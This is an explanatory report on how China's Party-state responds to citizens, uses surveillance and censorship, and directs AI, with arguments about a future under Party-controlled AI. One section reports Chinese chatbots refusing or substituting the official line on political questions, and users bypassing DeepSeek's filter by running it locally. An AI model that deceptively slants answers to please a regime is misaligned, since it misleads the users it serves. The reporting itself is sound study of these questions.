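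The effect of Party membership was small enough to be due to chance. The hint of joint action had the largest effect, although most people who commented on the draft thought it too mild to matter. The hint also raised the share of counties that posted a reply any visitor to the site could read, from 21 to 32 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public reply reaches all the discontented neighbours at once, whereas an official who fears a complaint to his superiors would rather settle the matter quietly.

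Replies did not always help. Just over half of the replies to the plain letter explained the rules for *dibao*, and the others asked for more details or referred the man to another office. Real petitioners also take a risk that the researchers did not. About 60 percent of the sites required a phone number, which an official who disliked a hint of protest could use to find and warn the writer.

Cities have a similar service, usually called the Mayor's Mailbox. For *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, Distelhorst and Hou (2017) sent these mailboxes 1,225 letters in five rounds in 2012 and 2013. The supposed writers included unemployed people, migrant workers, graduates and entrepreneurs, who asked about benefits, wages, taxes and starting a business. City governments gave a helpful answer to 43 percent of the letters, and the writer's social status made almost no difference.

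That result is respectable by the standards of democracies. In a comparable American experiment, state legislators helped with 42 percent of questions about unemployment benefits, though American election officials answered 78 percent of questions about voter identification. The comparison with legislators somewhat favors China, because a Chinese city government has a large bureaucracy and a state legislator has a few assistants. Economists later avoided this problem by asking city governments in three countries how to start a business. In China and Germany, 36 to 37 percent of cities answered, compared with 22 percent in the United States.

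However, when Distelhorst and Hou gave some writers recognisably Muslim names in the first round, officials were 33 percent less likely to help them than writers whose names gave no hint of ethnicity. The researchers found little sign of political calculation, so the gap looks like ordinary prejudice. They sent those letters in July 2012, almost five years before the mass detentions in Xinjiang began.

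### Complaints about polluters

Making a factory obey the law is a harder test of whether officials respond to the public than answering a letter, because it can cost their area money. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, ran such a test on 24,620 industrial plants that produce more than three quarters of China's industrial emissions. Meters at each plant send hourly readings to regulators and to a public website. On a typical day in 2019, about 1 percent of the plants broke an air pollution limit, but over the year a third of them broke some limit at least once. Most large plants already owned the equipment they needed to comply, but some switched it off at times to save on running costs.

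The researchers assigned the plants to groups at random. From May to December 2020, volunteers complained whenever a plant in one of the treatment groups broke a limit. For some plants they complained privately, by hotline, government website or direct message, or by phoning the firm. For others they posted the complaint on Weibo, a social media site similar to Twitter, and tagged the local environmental bureau. Private complaints cut later violations by about 25 percent and public complaints by more than 60 percent, compared with plants the volunteers did not complain about.

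Even slightly more publicity made officials work harder. The researchers paid a firm to add ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the Weibo posts. Regulators were 40 percent more likely to reply to these posts and nearly 65 percent more likely to inspect the plant. In cities where volunteers were watching 95 percent of the plants, sulphur dioxide in the air was 3.5 percent lower than in cities where they were watching 70 percent, so the complaints did not simply draw inspectors away from other polluters.

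Regulators already had every reading, so they learned from the complaints only that somebody minded. Regulators in two cities told the researchers that local politicians informally asked them to go easy on important firms, but that a protest could end a career. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints shifted regulators' attention from helping growth to avoiding unrest.

AI could give the Party constant, accurate data in every field, which local officials could hardly falsify, as the emissions network does on a small scale. The network's data did not make regulators enforce the law consistently. But violations had been falling since 2018, while the central government was treating pollution as a priority, so pressure from above probably worked too. Beijing had also invited the public to report polluters, whereas someone who complained about a policy closely identified with Xi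 could expect a different response.

### What censors remove

The Weibo complaints could work only because censors left them online. In articles published in 2013 and 2014, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied what censors take down. They first collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before the censors could reach them, and later found that about 13 percent had disappeared. Posts about events where people were gathering, or might gather, disappeared far more often than others, even when they supported the government. The researchers then wrote about 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 sites. Censors again removed posts about collective action and mostly left criticism of officials alone.

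Chen and colleagues point out that this fits the pattern in the county letters. Leaders learn from criticism where local government is failing, while a crowd can threaten them.

Later research makes the censors look less tolerant. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that much of the criticism that survived was a response to public consultations on new policies. Censors were more likely to delete unsolicited criticism. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that the messaging service WeChat was blocking hundreds of keyword combinations about COVID-19. Some were critical of the leadership, but others referred neutrally to the government's response. King and his colleagues collected their first set of posts in 2011, before Xi took office, so censors may also have become stricter since then.

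The Party's censorship works partly because few people are interested in getting round it, but that can change. In an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, economists gave some of them free tools for reaching blocked websites. Nearly half of those students never used the tools, and almost none of those who did spent time on foreign news. Students who were also encouraged for four months to read foreign news kept reading it afterwards and became more critical of the government.

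### How much of the support is real

The best-known evidence that Chinese people approve of their government comes from Harvard's Ash Center. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) analysed face-to-face interviews with more than 31,000 people, conducted between 2003 and 2016. Satisfaction with the central government rose from 86 to 93 percent, and satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level of government in the survey, rose from 44 to 70 percent. A real rise in satisfaction is plausible, because incomes grew fast in those years and the government extended health insurance and pensions to the countryside.

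The lower figures for local government show that people were willing to criticise some level of government, but they might have felt free to criticise the township and not Beijing. Preference falsification means stating a false opinion because the true one is risky, and respondents have an obvious reason to do it when a stranger asks about the national leadership. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, reports never having heard of anyone getting into trouble over a survey answer, but respondents can't be sure they are safe. Some also treat a survey as an exam and look for the correct answer.

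A list experiment lets people answer without revealing their opinion. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) asked one group how many of four items they trusted, but not which ones. The items were neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Another group saw the same list with the central government added.

Suppose the first group trusts 2.00 items on average and the second group 2.77. People were assigned to the lists at random, so both groups should trust the four shared items equally. The extra 0.77 must come from the central government, which means that about 77 percent of people trust it. The researchers still can't tell what any one person thinks, unless someone shown the longer list answers "zero" and so reveals that they distrust the government. Including items that most people trust, such as neighbours and colleagues, makes that answer rare. The main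 drawback of the method is imprecision. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is typically about eight percentage points either way.

For *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick asked the same questions directly and through list experiments. They ran two online surveys, in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people, and used quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province.

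| Statement | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | About 95% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people and responds to their needs | 90–94% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is the best I can think of | 85–89% | Just over 50% |
| I would not protest, because I fear the consequences | 8% | Nearly 40% |

The gap on the last question is wider than it looks, because the 8 percent is a share of those who said they would not protest and equals only about 5 percent of everyone asked.

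Careless answers could explain part of these differences. People who pick a number at random average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four, and the difference of 0.5 would be read as 50 percent agreement with the added item. Random answers therefore lower high figures and raise low ones, as in the table. But about 60 percent of respondents would have had to answer at random to turn 94 percent support for Xi into 67 percent. Carter and colleagues also got similar results when they excluded inattentive respondents. They think their estimates of support are, if anything, too high, because some respondents may have feared that the authorities were monitoring the online survey.

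Other list experiments found smaller gaps. Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 internet users in 2018 and measured trust in the central government at 90 percent with direct questions and 77 percent with the list experiment. For local government, the figures were 72 and 67 percent. Wenfang Tang found a gap of only four points in face-to-face interviews with a national sample in 2012–13. Carter and colleagues object that his list included things an interviewer could check, such as attending a weekly sports match, and that people sometimes count on their fingers in front of an interviewer.

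Even the lower estimates leave the Party with majority support, which is more than many elected governments have. Truex thinks the surveys almost certainly exaggerate that support but that it remains broad. The same figures imply a great deal of hidden opposition. If about a third of adults do not support Xi, that is more than 300 million people, but they don't all want the same alternative. Truex cites a study by Jee and Zhang in which about 42 percent of people opposed the present system, but around half of those opponents also rejected multi-party democracy.

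Support for the leadership does not extend to everything it does. Nicholson and Huang asked about the removal of the presidential term limit weeks after it happened. When asked directly, 60 percent of people who took a side said they supported it, but the list experiment estimated support at 37 percent. That estimate's margin of error was wide enough to include a narrow majority in favor.

Public opinion may have worsened since then. Michael Alisky, Scott Rozelle and Martin Whyte found that the share of people who believed hard work always pays off fell from 62 percent in 2014 to 28 percent in 2023. Some of the fall could be due to the change from face-to-face to online surveying.

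More recent surveys have dealt mostly with foreign policy, where honest answers are safer. *Public opinion in China is hardening on America and Taiwan* reports a hawkish turn in three surveys of 6,500 people by the Carter Center, an American think tank, in 2024 and 2025. The Chicago Council's *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* found people split over whether China should share world leadership or seek dominance, with only 11 percent wanting it to play no leading role. On Taiwan, Truex cites a survey in which 55 percent called armed unification acceptable and just as many called the status quo acceptable. Public opinion would therefore probably allow Xi to attack Taiwan, but it does not force him to.

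Surveys like these are becoming harder to run. Foreign polling firms may not survey people in China directly, according to Harvard University, so researchers need Chinese partners. Truex describes the 2000s as the best period, when Chinese and foreign universities ran large face-to-face surveys together. Most researchers now rely on paid online panels, which have too many young, urban and educated respondents and sometimes include bots. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs. Fieldwork also carries personal risks. In *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2020), 9 percent of surveyed scholars reported temporary detention or questioning, though long detention was rare.

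### Why an unelected government answers

Officials may respond to people who cannot vote them out because they fear unrest, need information, want a promotion or believe that helping people is their job. The experiments offer some support for each motive, and AI would affect each one differently.

Fear of unrest accounts for the largest effects. If AI let the police stop every protest before it began, county officials would no longer worry about a hint of joint action, and they might respond no more to a complaint on Weibo than to a private one. They might still respond to some complaints, since a third of counties answered the plain letter and private complaints also reduced pollution. But officials now know that private complaints can become public, as anger over lockdowns did in November 2022. Without that possibility, they might respond less to private complaints too.

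Distelhorst and Hou put more emphasis on the government's need for information. Their letters came from single individuals and contained no threat, yet cities answered many of them. Cities with more strikes and less farming gave better service. Distelhorst and Hou argue that a government without elections or a free press learns about its failures from citizens' letters. People stop writing if nobody answers, so the government has to answer well enough to keep the letters coming. An AI system could detect the same problems from payments, medical records and private messages, which would give the government less reason to answer anyone. The government might fix more problems because it would find them sooner, but the emissions data show that officials can know about a problem and not fix it.

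The two motives also lead to opposite forecasts about censorship. If censors tolerate criticism because it is informative, the Party would have less reason to allow it once AI supplied the information. If they remove posts mainly to prevent protests, the Party could let people say more once it no longer feared protests.

Promotion rules explain why a threat to write to higher officials worked almost as well as a hint of protest. County offices that handle online complaints are graded on speed and thoroughness, and the county's leaders get regular summaries. In the three-country experiment, Chinese cities were more responsive while their mayor awaited a promotion decision than afterward. AI would strengthen this motive, since it could read every letter and grade every reply. Local officials would then do more of whatever the leadership rewarded. That could mean better service than today, but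 only if the leadership still cared about service once it no longer feared unrest and no longer lacked information.

The Party might care about ordinary people out of conviction. A third of counties replied to the unemployed man's plain letter, though he had nothing to offer and threatened nobody. Xi's campaign against rural poverty also helped people who could do little for the Party in return. Belief in helping people is the one motive that AI would not weaken, but the experiments can't separate it from habit or from the rule that offices must reply to letters. Officials also treated people with Muslim names less favorably, so their goodwill did not extend equally to everyone.

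Most of these experiments took place before 2020, and none during Xi's third term. Officials now work under much stricter discipline, which might make them answer more letters while solving fewer problems. The experiments also tested only how local officials handled requests about local services. If AI took over that work, it would remove those officials' goodwill as well as their prejudices. Service would then depend on what the top leaders believed they owed the public, which no experiment has tested.

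## How the Party directs and uses AI today

AI already does some of the work that local officials, police officers and censors used to do. The Party leadership has published plans to use AI much more widely, and in 2026 it tightened its control over the companies and engineers that build AI.

### What the leadership has asked for

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi said that China had to "win superiority in the field of AI", according to the official account, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He wanted advanced chips and basic software that China could control itself, and wide use of AI in industry and research. He also said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", without specifying the risks, and asked for new laws and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers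 and respond to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou point out in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of specialist comments, that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks unprecedented.

Four months later the cabinet published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumption and government. It aims for 70 percent penetration of AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, with AI in use everywhere by 2035. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, interprets these targets as signals to officials and companies about where to put their effort. Officials can follow such signals too eagerly. A county office could install an AI system that nobody needs, much as some provinces built wind farms where there was little wind.

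The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, makes AI a theme of industrial, scientific, energy and education policy. In its proposals for the plan, the Party said China should use AI to "lead a paradigm shift in scientific research". In May 2026 Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state research academy, restated Xi's instructions in the Party journal Qiushi. He called AI a strategic issue that would affect whether China could seize the opportunities of a new industrial revolution, and wrote that models were moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution". Two months later, in his Shanghai speech, Xi himself warned about losing control of AI.

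### Whether Beijing wants human-level AI

These statements leave open whether the leadership is trying to build AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that it is, and traces the goal to a 2017 national plan. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two ministries backed a new institute to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans. In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths" to AGI, and in 2025 Shanghai set out a programme with several subfields.

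Kyle Chan and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh are among the researchers who doubt that China is racing towards AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the story of such a race "powerful, yet misleading", and says Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. In the DigiChina collection, Kristy Loke notes that after ChatGPT appeared, the government worked on access to data and computing power across the country instead of concentrating resources on a few chosen AGI companies. Helen Toner observes in the same collection that the account of the 2025 Politburo session mentioned neither AGI nor large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The professor who lectured at the session specialised in older fields such as computer vision.

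Much of the dispute is over how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, a category that includes any chatbot that handles many kinds of task. The Beijing institute fits the first meaning, but some of the Jamestown Foundation's examples fit the second better. For instance, more than 120 companies took part in a 2023 competition in Inner Mongolia for applications of "general AI", and they are unlikely to all have been building human-level AI.

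The same ambiguity affects the Five-Year Plan, which gives the term less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. Three months after the plan's adoption, Lu (2026) wrote in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Lu, who works at a Shanghai think tank, describes a Chinese approach that builds AI into the economy as infrastructure and an American one that bets on ever stronger models.

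The public evidence therefore shows that the leadership welcomes more capable AI but has not launched an open crash programme to reach human level. Johanna Costigan, another DigiChina contributor, calls policymakers "tacitly supportive" of AGI as long as it is useful and has basic safety mechanisms. Because Chinese companies are pursuing AGI anyway, tacit support may be enough for the Party to end up in control of AGI without having set out to build it. In September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said that AGI was certain to arrive and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

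### Who can stop a system

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang said, in Victor Shih's paraphrase to Patel, that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih expects the Party to appoint people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI who can stop the AI if necessary. He is "all but certain" that such people already work at DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, because every major Chinese internet company has them.

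Shih's example of an emergency is an AI system that produces material about Falun Gong faster than the censors can remove it. The same people could shut down a system that had begun to act on its own, so a shutdown mechanism designed for political control might also improve safety. However, it would work only on a company's own servers, so DeepSeek, for example, could not use it to switch off downloaded copies of its model.

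The government also checks chatbots before the public can use them. Under rules in force since August 2023, providers must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Their systems must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

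*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a national standard requires companies to reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal or undesirable", and to test each model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Wagner and Zhou say that current regulation deals mainly with political content, privacy and bias, although Chinese standards bodies increasingly discuss more extreme dangers.

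### New controls on engineers, models and layoffs

In 2026 the government began to guard AI engineers as strategic assets. Bloomberg reported that since the start of the year it had restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to leave the country, even for short trips. Officials had become more worried about losing talent after Meta bought Manus, a local AI company, for $2 billion. They made Meta undo the purchase. The travel limits may keep expertise in China for now, but they also give ambitious young researchers a reason to leave before they become important enough to be restricted.

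The government is also tightening its control over the models. In July officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), the controls would cover the transfer of the models themselves, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps.

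Within days, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. A social media account linked to state television said that companies could carry on business "as usual" (Stan 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Open releases can evidently continue for now, but the government would have a legal way to stop them if a model seemed too valuable or too dangerous to share.

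Also in October, the cabinet's office issued guidelines on jobs that AI might destroy. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, say that officials must assess the risk to employment before they approve AI projects with a large impact. The guidelines urge employers to give workers advance notice and help them move to other jobs. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* adds that the guidelines call for introducing AI first in dangerous work and understaffed industries, and more slowly in industries that employ many people. Chinese courts had ruled in the spring that companies may not fire workers simply to replace them with AI.

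These are real protections, and few governments have gone as far. They are also the closest the Party has come to saying how it would treat people whose work it no longer needed. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) mentions stronger social security for people in flexible jobs and changes to income distribution, but the guidelines do not specify who would pay for retraining or income support. They also call for early warning of employment risks, which would be useful to a government whether it cared about the unemployed or feared them.

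### What happens when police buy facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful study of AI and political control in China. It combines 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. In about 28,000 of the contracts, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

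Security agencies bought more AI in the three months after local unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. A growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras, so Beraja and colleagues made a second estimate, using 18 weather measurements and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day to predict local unrest. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather, but it has no obvious effect on what the police planned to buy. The second estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

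They then asked whether the AI worked. Some weather makes unrest more likely, and the question was whether it had less effect in places where the police already owned more AI. Their basic estimate is

effect of the weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × S,

where S is the local stock of police AI, in standard deviations above the average. In an average place, S is 0 and the effect is 0.92. In a place one standard deviation above average, it is 0.69, a quarter less. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no clear difference, so the result does not simply reflect a modern or well-run local government.

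The evidence that AI reduces unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases. The basic estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level, though it is significant with fuller controls. The data also come from news reports, so a measured fall in unrest might instead reflect police becoming better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors generally allow reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for milder and more serious events.

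The purchases also helped the industry. Companies that won a first security contract in a place with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 percent. Many of these products were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts probably helped by providing both money and huge collections of images for training. Dictatorships often discourage innovation by threatening inventors' property, but here repression created a market for it. Beraja and colleagues do not think that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of the country's progress in AI.

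### Surveillance equipment sold abroad

Chinese companies sell the same kind of technology to other governments. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest seller with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215, and the two countries had different customers.

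| Average number of deals per buying country | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Strong democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Weak democracies and autocracies were especially likely to buy AI from China in years of unrest. They did not buy more of other advanced Chinese technology in those years, which suggests they wanted the AI for political control. Their political institutions also tended to weaken around the time of the purchases, but the AI may not have caused this, because a government already dismantling checks on its power may buy cameras as part of the same effort.

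The study counts deals without weighting them by size, and China's share is only about 15 percent. It also shows what foreign governments wanted to buy rather than a campaign by Beijing to spread its political system. Even so, the Party has let Chinese companies sell other governments tools to use against their own citizens.

### Censorship, courts and prisons

Ryan and colleagues used tenders, company filings and job advertisements to describe how AI is spreading through the rest of the system. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute published their report, and the Human Rights Foundation, an American campaign group, funded it. Courts are under pressure to use AI to draft paperwork and to recommend judgments and sentences, and prisons are installing AI surveillance. Commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because few customers would pay for better ones. The state is therefore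 funding models that can monitor text, speech and video in minority languages.

Tenders and company filings show what agencies want and what sellers promise, but the equipment may work less well in practice. The evidence on censorship also shows AI in use. AI systems scan posts and delete banned material within seconds, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell such systems to smaller companies that have to obey the same rules. But more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers show that companies still need people to judge political and cultural meaning. The leadership wants more automation, and European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* reports that the Politburo's November 2025 session on the internet embraced AI as a tool of control.

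### What Chinese chatbots leave out

Outsiders can test the Party's rules directly by asking chatbots questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 percent of the time, and the five foreign models 0 to 3 percent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

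Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English to test whether Chinese models answer badly because decades of censorship have removed facts from the Chinese text they learn from. Refusals fell, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models remained much larger than the gap between languages. The gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, as one would expect if companies were obeying the rules. The Chinese model that refused least often was the only one released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu warn that such a comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals.

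Newer models often replace a refusal with the official view, which is harder for a user to notice. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen used the Party's framing in 94 percent of its answers to political questions in Chinese, and that DeepSeek did so in 78 percent. Another Chinese model, GLM-Z1, accurately answered all 32 questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese. The censorship seems to be aimed mainly at Chinese readers. It also protects China more than other governments. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about another country, though it found only limited evidence that they differ from American models on political requests in general.

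The Party also influences foreign models that it does not regulate. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, found that commercial models give more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that these models included the American GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Models learn from available text, and state media supply much of the text in Chinese.

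Outside China, users can undo some of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's online service sometimes returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk". Users can avoid that message by running the model on other computers instead of through the service. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects such as Tiananmen.

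### Medicine, services and safety

Most AI in China has nothing to do with repression. Scientists use it in climate research, medicine and astronomy, and to control the hot gas in experimental fusion reactors. In 2023, researchers from Alibaba and several hospitals published a system that screens ordinary CT scans for pancreatic cancer, which doctors usually find too late. In a test on about 20,000 patients, it found 93 percent of growths in the pancreas with very few false alarms. Local governments use language models to sort citizens' requests and draft replies, which may get people an answer sooner.

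Chinese companies' free release of model weights benefits the rest of the world, and the leading American companies have mostly not matched it. Users can adapt these models and run them without sending data to China. The releases also win Chinese companies customers and influence.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI developers also signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams. Scott Singer, writing in the DigiChina collection, thinks that advocates of AI safety remain a minority in Chinese technology policy but are gaining influence. The commitments are hard to verify from outside, and the national standard is much more specific about political content than about loss of control. Still, the Party has its own reasons to want AI that obeys, so safety research could advance without any change in the Party's politics.

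### Priorities in a system that people still run

The Party pursues both profit and control when they are compatible, as it does by letting registered companies sell models abroad. When they conflict, it accepts some drawbacks to keep control. For example, chatbots give Chinese users false answers about their own history, and engineers whom the country needs cannot travel freely. The protections for workers suggest that the leadership will also slow AI adoption to prevent hardship or unrest.

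These choices are better evidence of what leaders want from AI than of what they would do if nobody could resist them. Local police bought facial recognition after protests, in response to a threat that still existed. Their purchases don't show whether a government that no longer feared protests would stop buying such systems or find new uses for them. People also still choose what to buy, review posts and sign court judgments, and they can make exceptions or mistakes.

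How long that will last is uncertain. Shih believes the Party distrusts AI so much that it will want humans to check everything. But Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and that a larger share of the recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. In a crisis like 1989, patrol officers would be among those who had to decide whether to obey.

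## Arguments about a future under Party-controlled AI

A few authors have tried to work out how bad a future under Party-controlled AI would be, and why. They disagree about how much of the Party's record reflects its aims and how much reflects the limits on its power. They disagree less about the record itself.

### Machines that do not refuse

Amodei made the best-known pessimistic case in his January 2026 essay. Dictatorships today need people to carry out their orders, he writes, and there are often limits to how inhumane those people will be. A dictatorship that used AI instead would have no such limits. He puts the Party first among the actors he fears because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome inside China.

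Human reluctance restrains repression, but often only slightly. General Xu Qinxian's refusal did not keep the army out of Beijing in 1989, and Wang Yongzhi's release of detainees did not stop the detentions in Xinjiang. The expense and slowness of human staff probably restrain a dictatorship more. Xinjiang used 200,000 visiting officials to watch families, and watching families as closely across all of China would take about 11 million. Machines could remove both this practical limit and the moral one.

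An AI aligned with the Party would, by definition, not refuse its orders. A developer can train a model to refuse certain orders, and Anthropic's rules for its Claude models include a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. But whoever controls the training chooses the prohibitions, and in China that would be the Party.

Amodei moves too quickly from what the Party could do to what it would do. He suggests that a powerful AI could produce a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so. The government would still have to decide what to do with the people on the list.

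### Whether secure rulers would repress less

Oscar Delaney (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, thinks the Party might treat its critics more mildly in such a future than it does today. Delaney, who works on AI governance and prefers an American lead, argues that a government needs to rule harshly only if it fears losing power. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the Party, its leaders would have less to fear from a speech or a protest. Tiny drones could disable anyone who attempted serious violence, so the police would have less reason to monitor what people thought. Delaney concedes that entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control, and he is far from confident that this one would.

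A simple model shows how both forecasts could be reasonable. For each citizen, a ruler decides whether to repress him or leave him alone. A citizen who is left alone causes trouble with probability p, and the trouble costs the ruler D. Repression prevents the trouble but costs c, in guards, lost work and resentment. The ruler may also value obedience for its own sake, by an amount k for each person he represses. He represses a citizen when

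pD + k > c, or equivalently p > (c − k) / D.

AI lowers D, because drones and good intelligence help a government contain trouble, and it lowers c, because machines do the watching and guarding. Suppose that citizens have on average a 1 percent chance of causing trouble and that a few are much more dangerous, so that the share of citizens whose chance exceeds x is e^(−100x).

| | c | D | Repressed per 1,000 if k = 0 | Repressed per 1,000 if k = 4 |
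|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 200 | 7 | 50 |
| AI mainly makes trouble less dangerous | 5 | 40 | Fewer than 1 | 82 |
| AI mainly makes repression cheaper | 2 | 100 | 135 | 1,000 |
| AI lowers both by 80 percent | 2 | 40 | 7 | 1,000 |

These figures are illustrative. A ruler who cares only about survival (k = 0) represses fewer people if the danger falls faster than the cost, and more if the cost falls faster. If both fall by the same proportion, he represses the same number. A ruler who also values obedience has a motive to repress that doesn't weaken as he becomes safer. In the second row he represses more people than before, although the danger has fallen by four fifths and the cost by only half. He represses everyone, including people who pose no danger, once the cost of repression falls below the value he places on obedience.

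Much therefore depends on k. If Victor Shih is right that China's leaders refuse to give up control even when their rule is safe, k is well above zero. The Party loosened its control over farming and private business after 1978, which suggests that k was lower under Deng, at least in economic matters.

The danger may also fall less than Delaney expects. As Egorov and Sonin argue, a leader with a record of repression can expect harsher treatment if he loses power, so even a small remaining chance of a coup could keep him repressive.

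The model treats all repression alike, but AI could change the form repression takes. Amodei worries about a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and shapes all of their opinions. If that worked, p would fall for almost everyone and the government would have few people to punish, but people would not be free. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, saw no good evidence that machine learning could control minds in this way. They pointed out that algorithms struggle even to persuade people to buy one product over a nearly identical one. However, they were writing before the release of ChatGPT, and advertising is a poor guide to how much a trusted AI companion could influence someone's opinions.

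In the model, the ruler also knows how dangerous each person is. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that a real ruler never will. Suppose police scan a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a system that is right 99 percent of the time. It finds nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one suspect in a thousand is a real threat. If the police make the system less sensitive, they miss more of the real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

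Their arithmetic depends on an error rate that better AI could lower. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million would raise about one false alarm in this example. Even at 99 percent accuracy, an AI could cheaply investigate all 10,000 suspects again, and a second check with independent errors would leave about 100 innocent people under suspicion. The errors would not be fully independent, because people who hide their views would hide them from both checks. Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing when they argue that citizens learn which words and habits attract attention and avoid them, and that local officials adjust their figures to please their superiors.

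Inaccuracy protects people only if the government minds punishing the innocent or fears their anger, and officials in Xinjiang knowingly detained innocent people.

### Whether AI would prevent another Great Leap

Central planners have usually done worse than markets, partly because prices combine knowledge that is scattered among millions of people. Delaney thinks superintelligence could let a central authority process that much information for the first time. He writes that such an economy might not be fully efficient but would probably avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about the philosophy of AI, goes further in a comment on Delaney's post. He expects copies of one central AI, or other AIs that share its values, to run each part of the economy, because they would not waste effort on conflicting interests. Delaney is less sure, because he thinks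 AI might also make the economy too complex to plan from the centre.

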